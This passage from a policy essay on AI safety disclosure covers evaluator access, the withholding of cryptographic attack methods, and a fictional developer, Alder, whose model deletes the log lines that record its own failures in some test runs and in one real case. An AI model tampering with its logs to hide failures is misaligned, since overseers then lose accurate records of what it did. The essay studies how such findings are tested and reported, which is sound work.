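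Companies still decide what access outside evaluators get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including one that lets METR set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Assessors would worry less about not being invited back if they had contracts of at least two years that the company could not end early because it disliked a report.

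### When a company should keep a method secret

Some findings should stay partly secret, and in 2026 Anthropic handled two sets of cryptographic discoveries differently. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the standard cipher for protecting data. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other cryptographers could study them without putting anyone at risk.

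On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI announcing that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. But they told the public how to respond, which was to move to the government's newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies are moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

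Withholding the methods looks right. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, and some security researchers publish after 90 days to make sure it does. But nobody can patch a weakness in the mathematics behind cryptography, and replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government networks takes years. An attacker with the methods could do harm for that whole time.

The partial disclosure still caused problems. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a statement it issued with two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Outsiders could not tell which was closer to the truth. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled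 markets. The Rupture Brief also objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Because the companies withheld the discovery dates, nobody else can check that they told the government "promptly".

The companies could have avoided some of these problems by agreeing with officials on one description of the danger before anyone spoke. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of a dated, sealed record of the discoveries and commit to reviewing the need for secrecy every six months. Reviewers might conclude that the methods must stay secret for years, but they would have to make that decision again at each review.

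By the same reasoning, Anthropic's cuts to METR's report are harder to defend than withholding a method for breaking encryption. Criminals could use such a method, and the government already had the findings and could start protecting its networks. The redacted evidence about AI research would mainly help rival developers, and White's letter does not mention any public body that has seen it.

### One finding, from registration to publication

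Suppose a fictional developer called Alder adopts the whole scheme in 2027. Its researchers test whether a new model, which most of the staff already use, tampers with the log of its own actions. Day 0 is the day the test ends.

| Day | What happens | Who learns about it |
|---|---|---|
| −14 | Researchers register a test of 2,000 runs and define tampering in over 1% of them as serious | The assessor sees the plan, and the public sees a title and due date |
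| 0 | They find deleted log lines in 46 runs | The research team |
| 1 | They send a signed draft to the safety chief, the lawyers and the assessor at the same time | Those three |
| 3 | The head of product objects | The board's safety committee and the assessor |
| 10 | Engineers search the model's ordinary work and find one real case | The same people |
| 12 | Alder reports the case to New York and California and warns customers to store logs where the model can't edit them | Both states and the customers |
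| 20 | Alder proposes two redactions, and the assessor disputes one | The referee |
| 27 | The referee decides | Alder and the assessor |
| 45 | Alder publishes on its fixed quarterly date | Everyone |
| 136 | The next quarterly report describes whether the repair worked | Everyone |

The model tampered with the log in 2.3% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 3.1%. All 46 cases came from the 400 runs in which it failed its task, so it tampered with the log in 11.5% of its failures. A company choosing one number would prefer 2.3%, and a leaker would prefer 11.5%. Alder has to print both in the same sentence. The researchers read all 46 logs and concluded that in 31 the model had deleted only the lines that recorded its failure. They also include the interpretation they reject, that the model was just tidying up, and explain that tidying would have removed other lines too.

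The head of product, who wants to launch the model on day 60, thinks the test was unrealistic because nobody had told the model to leave its logs alone. The criticism is fair, and the executive can attach it to the report and ask for a second test, which gets its own entry in the register. In that test, the researchers tell the model not to edit its logs, and it edits them in only 8 of 2,000 runs. The second result is good news for Alder because it suggests a simple partial fix, but it can't replace the first, so both go into the report.

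Alder's lawyers doubt that the real case on day 10 meets the legal definition of an incident, but Alder reports it anyway, within New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline. On day 20, the company asks to remove the exact prompts used in the test and the 11.5% figure. The assessor agrees to remove the prompts because they could help someone make a model tamper with its logs. The referee keeps the percentage because the only objection is that it looks bad.

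If the chief executive refused to publish anything, the register would show an overdue test on day 46. The assessor's contract would let the assessor announce that Alder had withheld a result and say whether it was serious, but not reveal the result itself. Ending the contract would not cancel that right. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the refusal would also create a legal problem if Alder had put the scheme in its framework. Alder could amend the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. An employee who reported the breach to the state attorney general would probably have whistleblower protection.

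### What the scheme cannot prevent

Alder's managers could have avoided all this by never registering the test. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR has acknowledged that disclosure duties may discourage developers from looking for risks, and has suggested sharing some findings only with governments or trusted intermediaries. In the earlier model of a company's incentives, a company that must publish its results will not run a study if publication would harm it more than the study would benefit it, even if it keeps a good register. The assessor's right to propose tests helps a little. A law requiring particular tests would help more, because a company would have to explain why it hadn't run one.

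An assessor can also miss what nobody recorded, as in the OpenAI tests that ran without monitors. A dishonest company could show its assessor only the records that look good, and an assessor who depends on the company for access may not push hard enough to find the rest.

The scheme would not end leaks either. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to keep training may be unwilling to wait 45 days for a quarterly report, and may be right not to wait. If that employee went to a newspaper on day 5 of Alder's case, reporters might well print the 11.5% and leave out the 400. Alder could respond within hours by publishing the registered plan and the signed draft, and the assessor could confirm that both were genuine, but some readers would still remember only the percentage.
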